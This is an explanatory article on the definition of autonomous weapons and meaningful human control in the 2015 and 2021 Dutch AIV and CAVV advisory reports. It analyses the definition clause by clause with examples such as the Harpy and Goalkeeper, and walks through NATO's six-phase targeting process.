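# The Dutch advisory councils' definition of autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

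## The two Dutch advisory councils and the question they were asked

In October 2015, two Dutch advisory councils published a joint report on weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises the Dutch state on foreign policy, and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) is an independent body of international lawyers. States had not agreed on a definition of such weapons, so the councils wrote one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) defines an autonomous weapon as one that "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria" without a human intervening. Under the definition, people must first have decided to deploy the weapon, "on the understanding that" nobody can stop an attack after it has begun. The councils held that people can still have meaningful control over such a weapon because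 they decide beforehand whether, where and against what to use it. In a second report, in December 2021, the councils kept the definition and called for a ban on weapons that leave no room for human control.

### What the councils are

The AIV advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy, on request or on its own initiative. It has a chair and eight members, and each member chairs or vice-chairs one of its four permanent committees. Its main fields are European cooperation, human rights, development cooperation and security. In 2015 its chair was Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, a former secretary-general of NATO.

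The CAVV has a narrower brief. It advises the government and both houses of parliament on international law, according to Platform Rijksoverheid Online's web page *Advisory Committee on Public International Law*. Its members are experts in that field, appointed by royal decree. They work by consensus and answer general questions of law without investigating the facts of particular cases.

Neither council can bind the government. Dutch law requires the foreign minister to give parliament an opinion on a CAVV report within three months of receiving it, but the minister may disagree with the report. The government disagreed, for instance, with the substance of the CAVV's advice on draft UN guidelines for protecting the atmosphere. The ministers took nearly five months to answer the first report on autonomous weapons and about six to answer the second.

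### Why the government wanted advice

The immediate cause was an April 2013 UN report by Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. It dealt with what he called lethal autonomous robotics, weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns believed that such weapons violate human dignity. He asked states for a moratorium on testing, producing, transferring, acquiring and using them until states had agreed on an international framework. The same year, a group of non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, arguing that allowing machines to make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line.

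In August 2013 Dutch foreign minister Frans Timmermans told the peace organisation IKV Pax Christi that it was too early to say anything about a moratorium. His letter, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Dodelijke autonome robotwapens* (2013), also says that Heyns had not ruled out that some uses could be lawful, a point the campaign's slogans tend to obscure. One example was a defensive weapon in a traditional war between regular armies.

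Three months later, opposition member Bram van Ojik raised the matter of "killer robots" during the parliamentary debate on the defence budget, and defence minister Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert promised a written answer to Heyns's call. In that answer, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2013), dated 26 November, she wrote that her ministry was not working on such weapons and had no plans to. She added that existing international law applied to them in full, and she welcomed Heyns's recommendation that states check new weapons strictly against that law. She also complained that the debate lacked clear definitions. Van Ojik had asked about the moratorium, but she neither supported nor rejected it.

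### The forum in Geneva

Meanwhile, the international discussion was taking place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty whose restrictions are in five protocols, which deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A sixth protocol could in principle cover autonomous weapons.

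Delegations from 87 countries attended the first informal expert meeting on the subject, in May 2014. There the British organisation Article 36, in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015), proposed that states focus on the need for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Ninety countries took part in the second meeting, in April 2015. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, counted 18 of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate as showing interest in the concept (*Report on Activities*, 2015). States did not agree on what it meant, however. The French delegation found it "too vague", and the American delegation kept its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

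States in the CCW decide by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold up the rest. The Netherlands ran into this soon after the councils reported, when it argued at the annual meeting in November 2015 for a formal group of governmental experts to look further into meaningful human control. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) told parliament in *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* that several states thought the subject was not yet ready for this, and the meeting agreed only to a third informal session. (Bert Koenders had by then succeeded Timmermans as foreign minister.) The formal group did not start work until 2017.

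Some states and organisations would rather negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), which responded to the second report, argues for staying in the CCW because all the relevant players in autonomous weapons are in it. The ministers also doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would have much effect. Their argument is reasonable, but staying in the CCW leaves the pace of the talks to the governments with the least interest in new rules.

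### The request of April 2015 and the committee that answered it

Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert sent the two councils their request on 7 April 2015, six days before the second expert meeting opened. They began with weapons the Dutch forces already had. The Goalkeeper, a gun system on ships, and the Patriot, a ground-based missile that shoots down aircraft and other missiles, can both run largely automatically. How far their operators let them do so depends on the threat, since a faster attack leaves less time for a human response. The ministers then turned to fully autonomous weapons with artificial intelligence, which did not exist but were, in their view, no longer fanciful in the longer term. They put five questions, which the Dutch government's *Adviesaanvraag over autonome wapensystemen* (2015) sets out in this order:

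1. What role do the councils see for autonomous weapons, and for autonomous functions within weapons, in military action now and in the future?
2. Will the use of such weapons change how people account for their actions, given the ethical questions involved, and can the notion of meaningful human control, or some other notion, help?
3. In a 2013 report on armed drones the CAVV had written that every weapon, autonomous or not, falls under the same legal framework. Does the new debate give reason to add to that advice or revise it?
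4. What do the councils think of Heyns's call for a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons?
5. How can the Netherlands best contribute to the international discussion?

In the Dutch text of the second question, the ministers referred to meaningful human *intervention*. The councils based their answer on meaningful human *control* and also used that term in their English version of the question. Control is the broader term, because people can exercise it before an attack begins as well as during one.

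The fourth question was soon out of date. Heyns adjusted his position at the expert meeting later that month, as Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert noted in their 2016 letter. He now thought states should be able to develop autonomous weapons under meaningful human control and wanted a ban on those without it. The councils still answered the question as the ministers had put it, and advised against a moratorium.

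Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general, chaired the joint committee of eight that prepared the report. Isabelle Duyvesteyn, Bibi van Ginkel and Mirjam van Reisen joined him from the AIV. The CAVV supplied four professors: Terry Gill, Larissa van den Herik, Hans Lammers and Wouter Werner, who chaired the CAVV at the time. Cees Homan, a retired major general, served as corresponding adviser, and civil servants from the two ministries that had asked for the advice acted as liaison officers.

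The committee consulted four outside experts. Three were researchers: an ethicist of technology from Delft, a specialist in artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology from Tilburg, and a scientist from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The fourth, M. Struyk, directed the security and disarmament programme at PAX (formerly IKV Pax Christi). PAX had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the committee heard the case for a ban from one of its advocates. The AIV adopted the text on 2 October 2015 and the CAVV on 12 October. Because the technology was developing quickly, the councils confined most of their answers to the following ten years.

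### The rules a weapon has to meet

Much of the councils' reasoning depends on a few ideas they took from others, including the notion of critical functions. A modern weapon may do many things by itself, most of them of little legal interest. For example, a drone that refuels by itself in mid-air harms nobody by doing so. Selecting a target and engaging (attacking) it are different because they involve the use of force. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) call these two the critical functions, and the AIV and CAVV reserved the term "autonomous weapon" for weapons that perform both without a human.

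The law that matters most is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its requirements recur throughout the debate:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at military targets: a soldier may fire at an enemy fighter, but not at a civilian who is shooting in the air at a wedding.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not cause civilian harm that they can expect to be excessive next to the concrete and direct military advantage: flattening an inhabited block of flats to kill one sentry would break this rule.
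- **Precaution.** Attackers must take care throughout to spare civilians, by checking the target, choosing the weapon and the moment, giving a warning where they can, and stopping if circumstances change: a pilot about to bomb a bridge must break off if a full bus drives onto it and the expected deaths have become excessive.

None of these is easy to reduce to a formula. The standard for proportionality is a reasonable commander who weighs harm against advantage in good faith, using the information available at the time. That judgement is partly subjective, and the facts behind it can change within minutes. The councils therefore thought it highly unlikely that a weapon would be able to make the assessment independently within ten years, at least in most situations. They saw far less difficulty in simple surroundings, and said that defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles raise few,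 if any, legal problems.

The rules are even stricter outside armed conflict. Human rights law allows the police to use lethal force only in narrowly defined situations, and alternatives such as arrest are usually available. The councils concluded that using an autonomous weapon to kill particular people during police work would almost always be unlawful.

Lawyers also distinguish between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and the unlawful use of a weapon. Humanitarian law prohibits a weapon altogether if its user cannot direct it at military targets alone, if it causes unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can contain its effects. A computer virus that knocks out an enemy's military communications and then spreads to the ambulance service fails the last test. The councils found no reason to think that autonomous weapons fail any of these tests by definition. Such weapons have only the autonomy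 of their critical functions in common, so each needs its own assessment.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (from which the British organisation takes its name) already obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law permits it. In the Netherlands, a committee of military personnel and defence officials, known by its Dutch initials AIRCW, reviews the legality of new weapons and advises the minister of defence, who decides whether the armed forces may use them. The committee dates from 1978 and may consult scientists, manufacturers, other ministries and non-governmental organisations. It publishes its advice online, except what it withholds for commercial or operational reasons.

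Dutch diplomats have long promoted the Article 36 review abroad, and at the April 2015 meeting the Netherlands was one of five countries to recommend it for assessing autonomous weapons. The procedure is limited because each state judges its own weapons by its own reading of the law. According to Wareham, the ICRC told the same meeting that national reviews were no substitute for considering limits at the international level.

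### The second round

The councils had recommended that the government revisit their advice after five years, and on 30 June 2020 it asked for an update. The AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* also cites rapid advances in robotics and artificial intelligence and new insights from the international talks. The government also had to prepare for the CCW states' five-yearly review conference, due in late 2021. Foreign minister Stef Blok told parliament that the government would re-evaluate its position on the basis of the new advice.

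This time the government asked nine questions, seeking guidance on military strategy and arms control, on how much control governments still have over the technology, and on the danger of terrorist groups using autonomous weapons. In the English edition of their reply, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the AIV and CAVV explain that they organised it around issues that cut across the questions rather than answering them one by one. Another retired lieutenant general, Jan Broeks, chaired the committee, and Van den Herik, Van Ginkel and Lammers served for a second time. The list of experts grew from four to 21 and now included officials from NATO and the European Defence Agency, along with three unnamed specialists from Dutch military intelligence.

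| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2015 | The government requests advice |
| October 2015 | The AIV and the CAVV adopt their first report |
| 4 March 2016 | The government responds and supports the definition |
| 30 June 2020 | The government requests an update |
| December 2021 | The councils issue their second report, in the month of the CCW review conference |
| 11 April 2022 | Date of the English edition |
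| 17 June 2022 | The government responds and accepts the call for a ban |

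## The 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, clause by clause

A weapon has to meet four conditions to count as autonomous under the 2015 definition:

1. Selection: the weapon "selects and engages targets" without human intervention.
2. Criteria: those targets match "certain predefined criteria".
3. Deployment: people have decided beforehand to deploy the weapon.
4. Abort: people cannot stop the attack once it has begun.

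The selection and abort conditions exclude weapons with less autonomy, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft, while the criteria and deployment conditions exclude hypothetical weapons with more, which would choose their own kinds of target or start their own attacks. The AIV and CAVV wanted to clearly distinguish future autonomous weapons from existing weapons with some autonomous functions, and few weapons in service in 2015 met all four conditions.

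### What each condition includes and excludes

To meet the selection condition, a weapon has to perform both critical functions by itself. The Israeli Guardium, an unmanned vehicle that patrols borders, can drive itself, but people fire its weapons by remote control, so it does not meet the condition. The American X-47B, an experimental unmanned combat aircraft, had by 2015 autonomously refuelled in mid-air, landed on an aircraft carrier and identified a target. None of these tasks involved attacking a target the aircraft had selected itself, so it does not meet the condition either.

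"Selecting" here means picking out an individual target, since people have already chosen the type. The councils held that the weapon makes no decisions, because it only follows rules that people wrote and reacts to signals from its sensors. The verb is still ambiguous, and Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, note that the scholar Heather Roff criticised the American definition, which uses the same verb, for leaving it unclear whether selecting a target includes detecting it. The ICRC's 2016 definition removed this doubt by listing searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection, but the Dutch definition has no such list.

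The clause on target criteria requires people to choose the kind of target in advance, for example enemy aircraft, tanks or incoming missiles. The councils also described autonomous weapons as operating only in a set area for a set time, but they put neither limit into the definition. A weapon that stays deployed for months before attacking can therefore meet the definition.

The deployment condition does little to distinguish existing weapons from one another, because people have to deploy all of them. It rules out a hypothetical weapon that would set its own military objective and determine when and where to attack. In 2015 the councils called this a fully autonomous weapon and thought it unlikely that anyone would develop one within the next few decades. The condition also identifies when people commit themselves to using force: when they deploy and activate the weapon, some time before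 it strikes. Their decision is part of the wider loop, the whole targeting process in which the councils located human control.

The abort condition excludes any weapon whose operators can still stop an attack. It narrows the category more than the other three conditions do. A Goalkeeper in automatic mode meets those three, because after a crew has switched it on, it finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself, according to criteria that people programmed. It falls outside the definition only because its crew can still stop the attack.

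### The English and Dutch wording

The English report gives the definition in two slightly different versions. In chapter I the weapon "engages" targets that match "criteria", while in the chapter VII summary it "attacks" targets that match "characteristics". Kayser and Denk (2017) quoted the chapter VII wording in *Keeping Control*, a survey of European governments' positions for PAX. Taddeo and Blanchard printed the chapter I wording, which they took from a working paper that the Dutch government submitted in Geneva in 2017.

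The difference between the two wordings arose in translation, not from a change of policy. The Dutch original, the AIV's *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015), uses *aanvalt* (attacks) and *kenmerken* (characteristics) in both chapters. It does say that the weapon works *zelfstandig* (independently) in chapter I and *zonder menselijke tussenkomst* (without human intervention) in chapter VII, but this small variation doesn't seem to affect the definition.

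The English and Dutch texts may also differ on whether the deployer's beliefs matter. In the English, people deploy the weapon "on the understanding that" they cannot stop the attack, which might refer to what they believe at the time. The Dutch has no such phrase and describes a situation *waarbij een mens niet meer kan ingrijpen*, in which a person can no longer intervene. Suppose a commander launches a weapon in the belief that its radio link works, while the enemy is already jamming it. The weapon meets the abort condition under the Dutch wording, but not under a literal reading of the English, because the commander expected to be able to stop it. The Dutch wording is better, because the commander's mistaken belief does not provide any control over the attack.

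The Dutch text also calls the targets' characteristics *voorgeprogrammeerde* (pre-programmed), which is narrower than the English "predefined" and is difficult to apply to weapons that learn to recognise their targets from examples.

### In, on and out of the loop

The councils sorted weapons into three classes taken from *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The classes differ in what people do while a weapon selects and attacks a specific target, so the "loop" in their names refers to the narrow loop.

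With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon carries out the attack. Most guided munitions work like this. An early example is the acoustic torpedo that German submarines fired during the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, switched on its microphones and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller, but the submarine's crew had already found the ship and aimed at it. In 2015, the councils called such weapons semi-autonomous. Some of them are "fire and forget" weapons, which nobody can redirect or recall after launch. These meet the definition's abort condition but not its selection condition.

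With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Such weapons meet the selection, criteria and deployment conditions but not the abort condition. Most of those that existed in 2015 were defensive. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries, including the Netherlands, that had or were developing them.

With a human out of the loop, the weapon does the same, but nobody can stop the attack after activating the weapon. The operators know the type of target, the search area and the time limit, but not which individual target the weapon will hit. This is the only class that meets all four conditions, as the councils pointed out.

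When the councils adopted Scharre and Horowitz's scheme, they made one slip, changing "specific groups of targets" to "specific types of targets". The Dutch text likewise refers to categories. In the original scheme, a human is in the loop if he or she has chosen individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular cluster of tanks. Read literally, the councils' version would put a human in the loop of nearly every weapon, because people always choose the type of target. The rest of the chapter shows that the councils did not mean it that way.

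The councils also defined autonomy more narrowly than Scharre and Horowitz, who count a weapon as autonomous when it attacks specific targets that no human has chosen, and who treat supervised weapons as a subtype. The councils required in addition that nobody can stop the attack, but they did not apply this requirement consistently. They called the on-the-loop class "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". In a passage on strategy, they also gave air and missile defences as examples of autonomous weapon systems that can have a stabilising effect, although defences that a person can override are not autonomous weapons under their definition.

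### The definition applied to particular weapons

The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile for attacking targets on land, clearly fails the selection condition because people choose its target. With the latest version in 2015, they could also choose a new target while the missile was in flight. A separate anti-ship missile of the same name, which the United States had in the 1980s, searched for ships by itself. Scharre and Horowitz describe it as a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area looking for a type of target. It would probably have met the definition.

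The Goalkeeper and the Patriot do not meet the abort condition because their operators can intervene. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea, is a less clear case. According to the councils, it can tell people from animals, holds its fire when an intruder raises his arms, and has both a fully automatic mode and a mode in which people fully control the use of force. They listed it as a weapon that has autonomous functions but is not an autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz found that some sources reported the gun could fire by itself under supervision, while others reported that a person always had to authorise the shot. Either way, a human would be in or on the loop, so the councils' classification holds unless a unit leaves the gun in automatic mode with nobody able to stop it.

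The councils were vaguer about the Brimstone, an air-launched missile used against armoured vehicles, and about sensor-fuzed weapons, which release several submunitions that home in on tanks. They wrote that these "share most of" the features of out-of-the-loop weapons, without saying which features were missing. Scharre and Horowitz classify sensor-fuzed weapons as in-the-loop weapons. Such a weapon is in the air so briefly that it is useless unless its crew already knows where a particular group of tanks is. The same test can be applied to the Brimstone. If the crew fires the missile at a column they have identified, they have selected the targets. If they send it to search an area for any armoured vehicle, the missile selects the targets, and without a way to call it back, it meets all four conditions.

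The Harpy is the councils' main example of an autonomous weapon. This Israeli aircraft flies a search pattern over an area and dives into any radar installation that matches its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also destroys radars. The HARM flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour and has a range of 90 kilometres, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to find a radar that its operators may not know about. The difference is that the Harpy can search for longer and over a wider area; its sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's. The Harpy met every condition of the 2015 definition, but the councils placed it in another category in 2021.

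Naval mines are harder to classify. Scharre and Horowitz observe that discussions of autonomous weapons usually leave mines out because they are simple and predictable and people know where they are. Taddeo and Blanchard regard a landmine as merely automatic, since it reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal. The Dutch definition contains neither exception. A mine that explodes only when it detects the sound of a certain class of ship meets all four conditions if the mine selects the individual ship, the navy has set the criteria and decided to lay it, and nobody can stop it. A contact mine explodes against any hull, so it is doubtful whether it applies target criteria. A mine that its owners can switch off remotely fails the abort condition.

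The councils probably did not intend their definition to cover ordinary sea mines, but one kind, the PMK-2, fits it under any interpretation. The PMK-2, which Russia and China had in service in 2015, is a capsule that opens when a ship passes and releases a torpedo to pursue it. Scharre and Horowitz considered the PMK-2 closer to a loitering munition than to a traditional mine.

A manufacturer could sell two versions of a loitering munition with the same airframe, sensor, software and warhead, and put a radio link in only one of them, so that an operator can break off its attack. Under the 2015 definition, only the version without the link would be an autonomous weapon.

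The verdicts on the two versions, like the one on the mine, follow from the four conditions and not from anything the councils decided.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the individual target? | Can people stop the attack? | Autonomous under the 2015 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk (land attack) | People | Latest version: they can redirect it | No |
| Goalkeeper | The weapon, in automatic mode | Yes, but perhaps too late | No |
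| Patriot | The weapon, in automatic mode | Yes, but perhaps too late | No |
| SGR-A1 | People, or the gun in automatic mode | Yes, if someone supervises it | No, unless nobody can stop it |
| Brimstone | The crew or the missile, depending on its use | Not if the crew has no way to call it back | Only if it searches for its own target |
| Harpy | The weapon | No | Yes |
| Naval mine set for a class of ship | The mine | Not without a remote switch | Yes |
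| Loitering munition with abort link | The weapon | Yes, while the link works | No |
| Loitering munition without abort link | The weapon | No | Yes |

### The dependence on a communications link

The two versions of the loitering munition show a weakness in the abort condition. Both are equally likely to mistake a civilian radar for a military one, yet only one counts as autonomous. The other can become autonomous in mid-flight, with no change to its design, if the enemy jams its link or the operator switches the link off to avoid detection. This is likely to happen often, because one advantage the councils saw in autonomous weapons was that they can work where communication is difficult or impossible.

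A defender of the condition can answer that only an operator with a working link can break off the attack when circumstances change, as the rule of precaution requires. This is a good reason to ask about the link before every mission, but a weaker reason to classify the weapon by it, since the link may work on one mission and not on the next.

Whether a weapon counted as autonomous made little difference to the councils' recommendations in 2015, because they wanted meaningful human control over all weapons and opposed a moratorium on autonomous ones. It would matter much more in a treaty. If states banned weapons that meet this definition, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a radio link that lets an operator stop an attack.

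The abort condition also has less support than the councils suggested. In a footnote they wrote that their definition reflects those of the ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Heyns and the US Department of Defense. But the department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre and Horowitz reproduce, expressly includes supervised weapons that "allow human operators to override operation". Heyns wrote of weapons that need no further human intervention once activated, not of weapons that rule it out. The ICRC's 2016 definition requires only that a weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch comes closest to the Dutch position, since it has called the supervised defensive systems "precursors" of the weapons it fears. But Scharre and Horowitz, whose paper the footnote cites, say that all four definitions describe a weapon that selects and engages targets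 on its own, and they don't mention whether anyone can stop it.

### Weapons too fast to stop in time

The councils acknowledged that the operator of a Goalkeeper or Patriot system may have too little time to prevent a wrong engagement, though the operator can shut the system down afterwards. A person on the loop may therefore be no more able to prevent the first wrong engagement than a person out of the loop.

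Whether such a weapon meets the abort condition depends on what counts as "an attack". If it means the whole period in which the Goalkeeper is running, the crew can stop it at any time. If it means a single burst of fire at a single object, the crew often cannot stop it, and the Goalkeeper would be an autonomous weapon whenever it fires too quickly for them to intervene. The councils do not specify which meaning they intend in the definition. In their chapter on the law, they describe an attack as a use of force against an opponent, which fits a single burst at least as well as the whole period. But they must have meant the whole period, because otherwise they could not have excluded the Goalkeeper.

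Scharre and Horowitz give better reasons for treating these defences separately. They protect ships, vehicles and bases, they fire at missiles, rockets and aircraft, and their operators are close enough to disable them by hand if the software fails. Each of these facts lowers the risk to civilians, but the Dutch definition mentions none of them. It excludes all supervised weapons, whatever they shoot at. A supervised sentry gun that fires at people is therefore excluded just as a Goalkeeper is, even if its operator has half a second to react.

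The American directive is more careful here, describing supervised weapons as designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Similar wording in the Dutch definition would have limited the exclusion to weapons under effective supervision. But the definition would have been harder to apply, and the councils might have had to count some defensive weapons in Dutch service as autonomous.

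### Learned target recognition

The criteria condition suits a weapon like the Harpy, whose makers can specify which radar signals it should look for, better than it suits machine learning. To teach a neural network to recognise tanks, developers typically show it thousands of labelled images, and the network adjusts its internal settings until it can tell tanks from other objects. People have chosen the category, but nobody has written down the features the network uses to recognise a tank, and even its developers may not know what they are.

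If the criteria are the types of target, a weapon with such a network meets the condition, because people decided in advance that it should attack tanks. If they are the features that identify a tank, it arguably does not, and the Dutch phrase about pre-programmed characteristics supports this narrower reading. The broader reading makes more sense, because the narrower one would exclude many weapons only because their makers understand them less well, and that is not a good reason to worry about them less.

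The broader reading works only if the network stays as it was when people tested it. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a warning from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that a system that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the one that people verified, and this also undermines an Article 36 review. The councils expected weapons that learn their own rules to come much later, and put them in their 2015 class of fully autonomous weapons. Yet they also described that class as weapons that run the entire targeting process, including setting the military objective. A weapon that people launch at a chosen time and place, but that changes its criteria for a target after launch, does not clearly belong in either the autonomous or the fully autonomous class.

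Kayser and Denk show that other European governments treated predefined criteria as a reason not to call a weapon autonomous. Italy used "highly automated" for systems that follow criteria set by people for the type of target, the area and the time, which is almost exactly how the councils described an autonomous weapon. It kept "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for those that act on rules they have learned themselves. France likewise had in mind a future weapon that could select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set. Britain set a still higher threshold, requiring an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The Netherlands regarded the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, but it would be highly automated under Italy's description and fall well short of Britain's threshold. These governments therefore meant different things when they said that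 they opposed autonomous weapons or had no plans to develop them.

### A rival definition and the case for keeping the Dutch one

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions that states and international organisations had put forward between 2012 and 2020, including the Dutch one. They found four recurring elements: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of the weapon. Only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning. Only the Chinese and Dutch definitions explicitly require that nobody can stop the weapon; China calls this "impossibility for termination". The Chinese definition also requires, among other things, that the weapon kills regardless of conditions or targets, so it covers far fewer weapons than the Dutch one.

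One of their complaints is that governments confuse autonomy with a lack of human control. In their view, autonomy is a system's ability to operate without another agent intervening, while control is what people can still do about the system, so a highly autonomous system can also be under a high degree of human control. They direct the criticism at the French definition, but it also applies to the Dutch abort condition, because the councils made the absence of one form of control part of their definition of an autonomous weapon.

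Taddeo and Blanchard proposed their own definition, which they call value-neutral. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening. It may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. People deploy it to use physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack" a target unaided. It counts as autonomous whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

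This definition avoids several problems with the Dutch one. A weapon's classification doesn't change if its radio link breaks, weapons are no longer excluded because someone is supervising them, and the definition allows for learning. But it is hard to use, because a military lawyer would need to know a good deal about a weapon's software to say whether it changes its internal states in the required way. The "or" in "identify, select or attack" also makes the definition broad. It could include a sophisticated homing missile that attacks a target a pilot has chosen, which the councils had good reason to leave out.

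In the doctoral thesis *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Delft University of Technology, 2024), Verdiesen considered the new definition but kept the Dutch one. Verdiesen called the new definition a valuable addition to the debate, but said it omits the requirements that targets match predefined criteria and that the weapon go into action only after a human decision. Verdiesen argues that, from a military perspective, both are imperative for using such weapons responsibly.

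Both requirements are sensible, and a commander could turn them into instructions, but they may not belong in a definition. Taddeo and Blanchard left out the conditions for acceptable use so that people who disagree about those conditions could still agree on which weapons they are discussing. The councils' definition excludes a weapon that attacks without predefined criteria, rather than treating it as an irresponsible autonomous weapon, so the councils needed a separate class of fully autonomous weapons to cover it. Verdiesen's two reasons also support only the criteria and deployment conditions, not the abort condition, which causes most of the problems.

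## Where humans decide: the attack itself and the wider targeting process

The central claim of the 2015 report is that an autonomous weapon moves the human decision to use force earlier but does not remove it. A rifleman makes this decision just before firing, while a commander using a weapon that finds its own targets makes it when deploying and activating the weapon. The strike may follow minutes or hours later.

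### The narrow loop and the wider loop

The AIV and CAVV pointed out that "the loop" can refer to two things. The narrow loop is the selection and engagement of a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, plan the mission and consider its possible effects on civilians. An autonomous weapon removes people from the narrow loop but leaves them in the wider one. Only a fully autonomous weapon, as the councils defined it in 2015, would remove people from both.

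The councils also wrote that inside the narrow loop "the weapon does not make any decisions", since it only follows rules that people made. A few lines earlier, they had written that it "decides which specific target" to attack. The denial is fair if it means that a machine cannot bear responsibility for a choice, but it does not follow that a person made the choice. For example, a signal that the weapon picks up an hour after launch, and that nobody knew about at launch, may determine which of two ships it hits.

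The councils' summary was more careful, stating that nobody decides to attack a specific target and that this decision is "implicit in the decisions to deploy and activate" the weapon. The commander therefore has to predict more than a rifleman does, including how likely the weapon is to misinterpret sensor data and whether its settings could allow attacks on the wrong objects. Uncertainty about the weapon's behaviour matters less where there are only military targets. The councils added that a commander should show greater restraint because of the delay between activation and attack, and cannot use that delay as an excuse afterwards.

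### NATO's six phases

The councils based their account of the wider loop on NATO's targeting doctrine, as described in Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015). Before the process begins, the member states' representatives in the North Atlantic Council set strategic goals and approve broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or military supplies. A joint force commander turns these into operational goals, and the staff work through six phases. In an annexe to their report, the councils matched each phase with the law most relevant to it. The last column of the table below applies the phases to an autonomous weapon.

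| Phase | What happens | Law that weighs most | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | The commander sets the goals and guidelines of the operation | The law as a guideline: goals must fit the mandate, the rules on when states may use force, and humanitarian law | People |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | Staff identify and rank targets, and list what nobody may attack | Distinction | People |
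| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match the available weapons to the targets | Distinction and precaution | People |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander assigns weapons and units, using detailed estimates of civilian harm | Proportionality and precaution | People |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | The unit plans the mission in detail and activates the weapon | Proportionality and precaution | People until activation, then the weapon |
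| 6. Assessment | Staff examine the effects and recommend changes | Reporting of civilian harm, and accountability under all the rules | People |

The phases are less distinct in practice than in the table. The councils noted that staff often go back and forth between them and that most legal rules matter in several phases. In phase 5, for instance, the assigned unit repeats much of the work of the first four phases in greater detail.

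Target selection takes up most of phase 2, though it sounds like a single act when people discuss autonomous weapons. Ekelhof (2018) describes it in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drawing on military courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Analysts study how the parts of an enemy system depend on one another, which can take months. Other staff check the intelligence and test each proposed target against the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's aims. Advisers then present the targets to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends them. All this happens before anyone launches a weapon, and sometimes before anyone chooses one. Ekelhof therefore objects to treating target selection as a function of the weapon alone.

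### A radar-hunting munition in all six phases

In a hypothetical example, a navy at war has a munition that works like the Harpy but searches for ships' radars, so it meets the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon.

**Phase 1.** The government has authorised the navy to protect a convoy. The force commander sets the goal of preventing enemy missile boats from finding the convoy, and the legal staff check that this goal fits the mandate.

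In phase 2, intelligence staff establish that the boats use a search radar with a distinctive signal. To satisfy the rule of distinction, they check that no merchant ship, coastguard vessel or hospital ship in the region carries the same radar. The commander approves this class of boat as a target. Nobody knows how many boats are at sea or where each one is.

In phase 3, weapons specialists compare the munition with a helicopter, whose crew could identify each boat by sight but would have to fly within range of the boats' missiles. They also study test results to see how often the munition mistakes a civilian navigation radar for the military one. If the navy also had a version with an abort link, the rule of precaution would be a reason to choose it.

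In phase 4, shipping data show that a ferry route crosses the southern edge of the proposed search area. The commander moves the area north, to a stretch of open water 40 kilometres long and 30 wide. The commander then weighs the possible harm to a passing fishing boat against the advantage of blinding the missile boats, and assigns one munition for 90 minutes.

**Phase 5.** The launch crew program the munition with the search area, the radar signal to match and the time limit. The officer in charge checks the latest surveillance for civilian ships, judges that the attack is still lawful and orders the launch. This is the last legal judgement a human makes before the strike. After 50 minutes the munition detects a matching signal and dives. If it had found nothing, it would have dropped into the sea when its time ran out.

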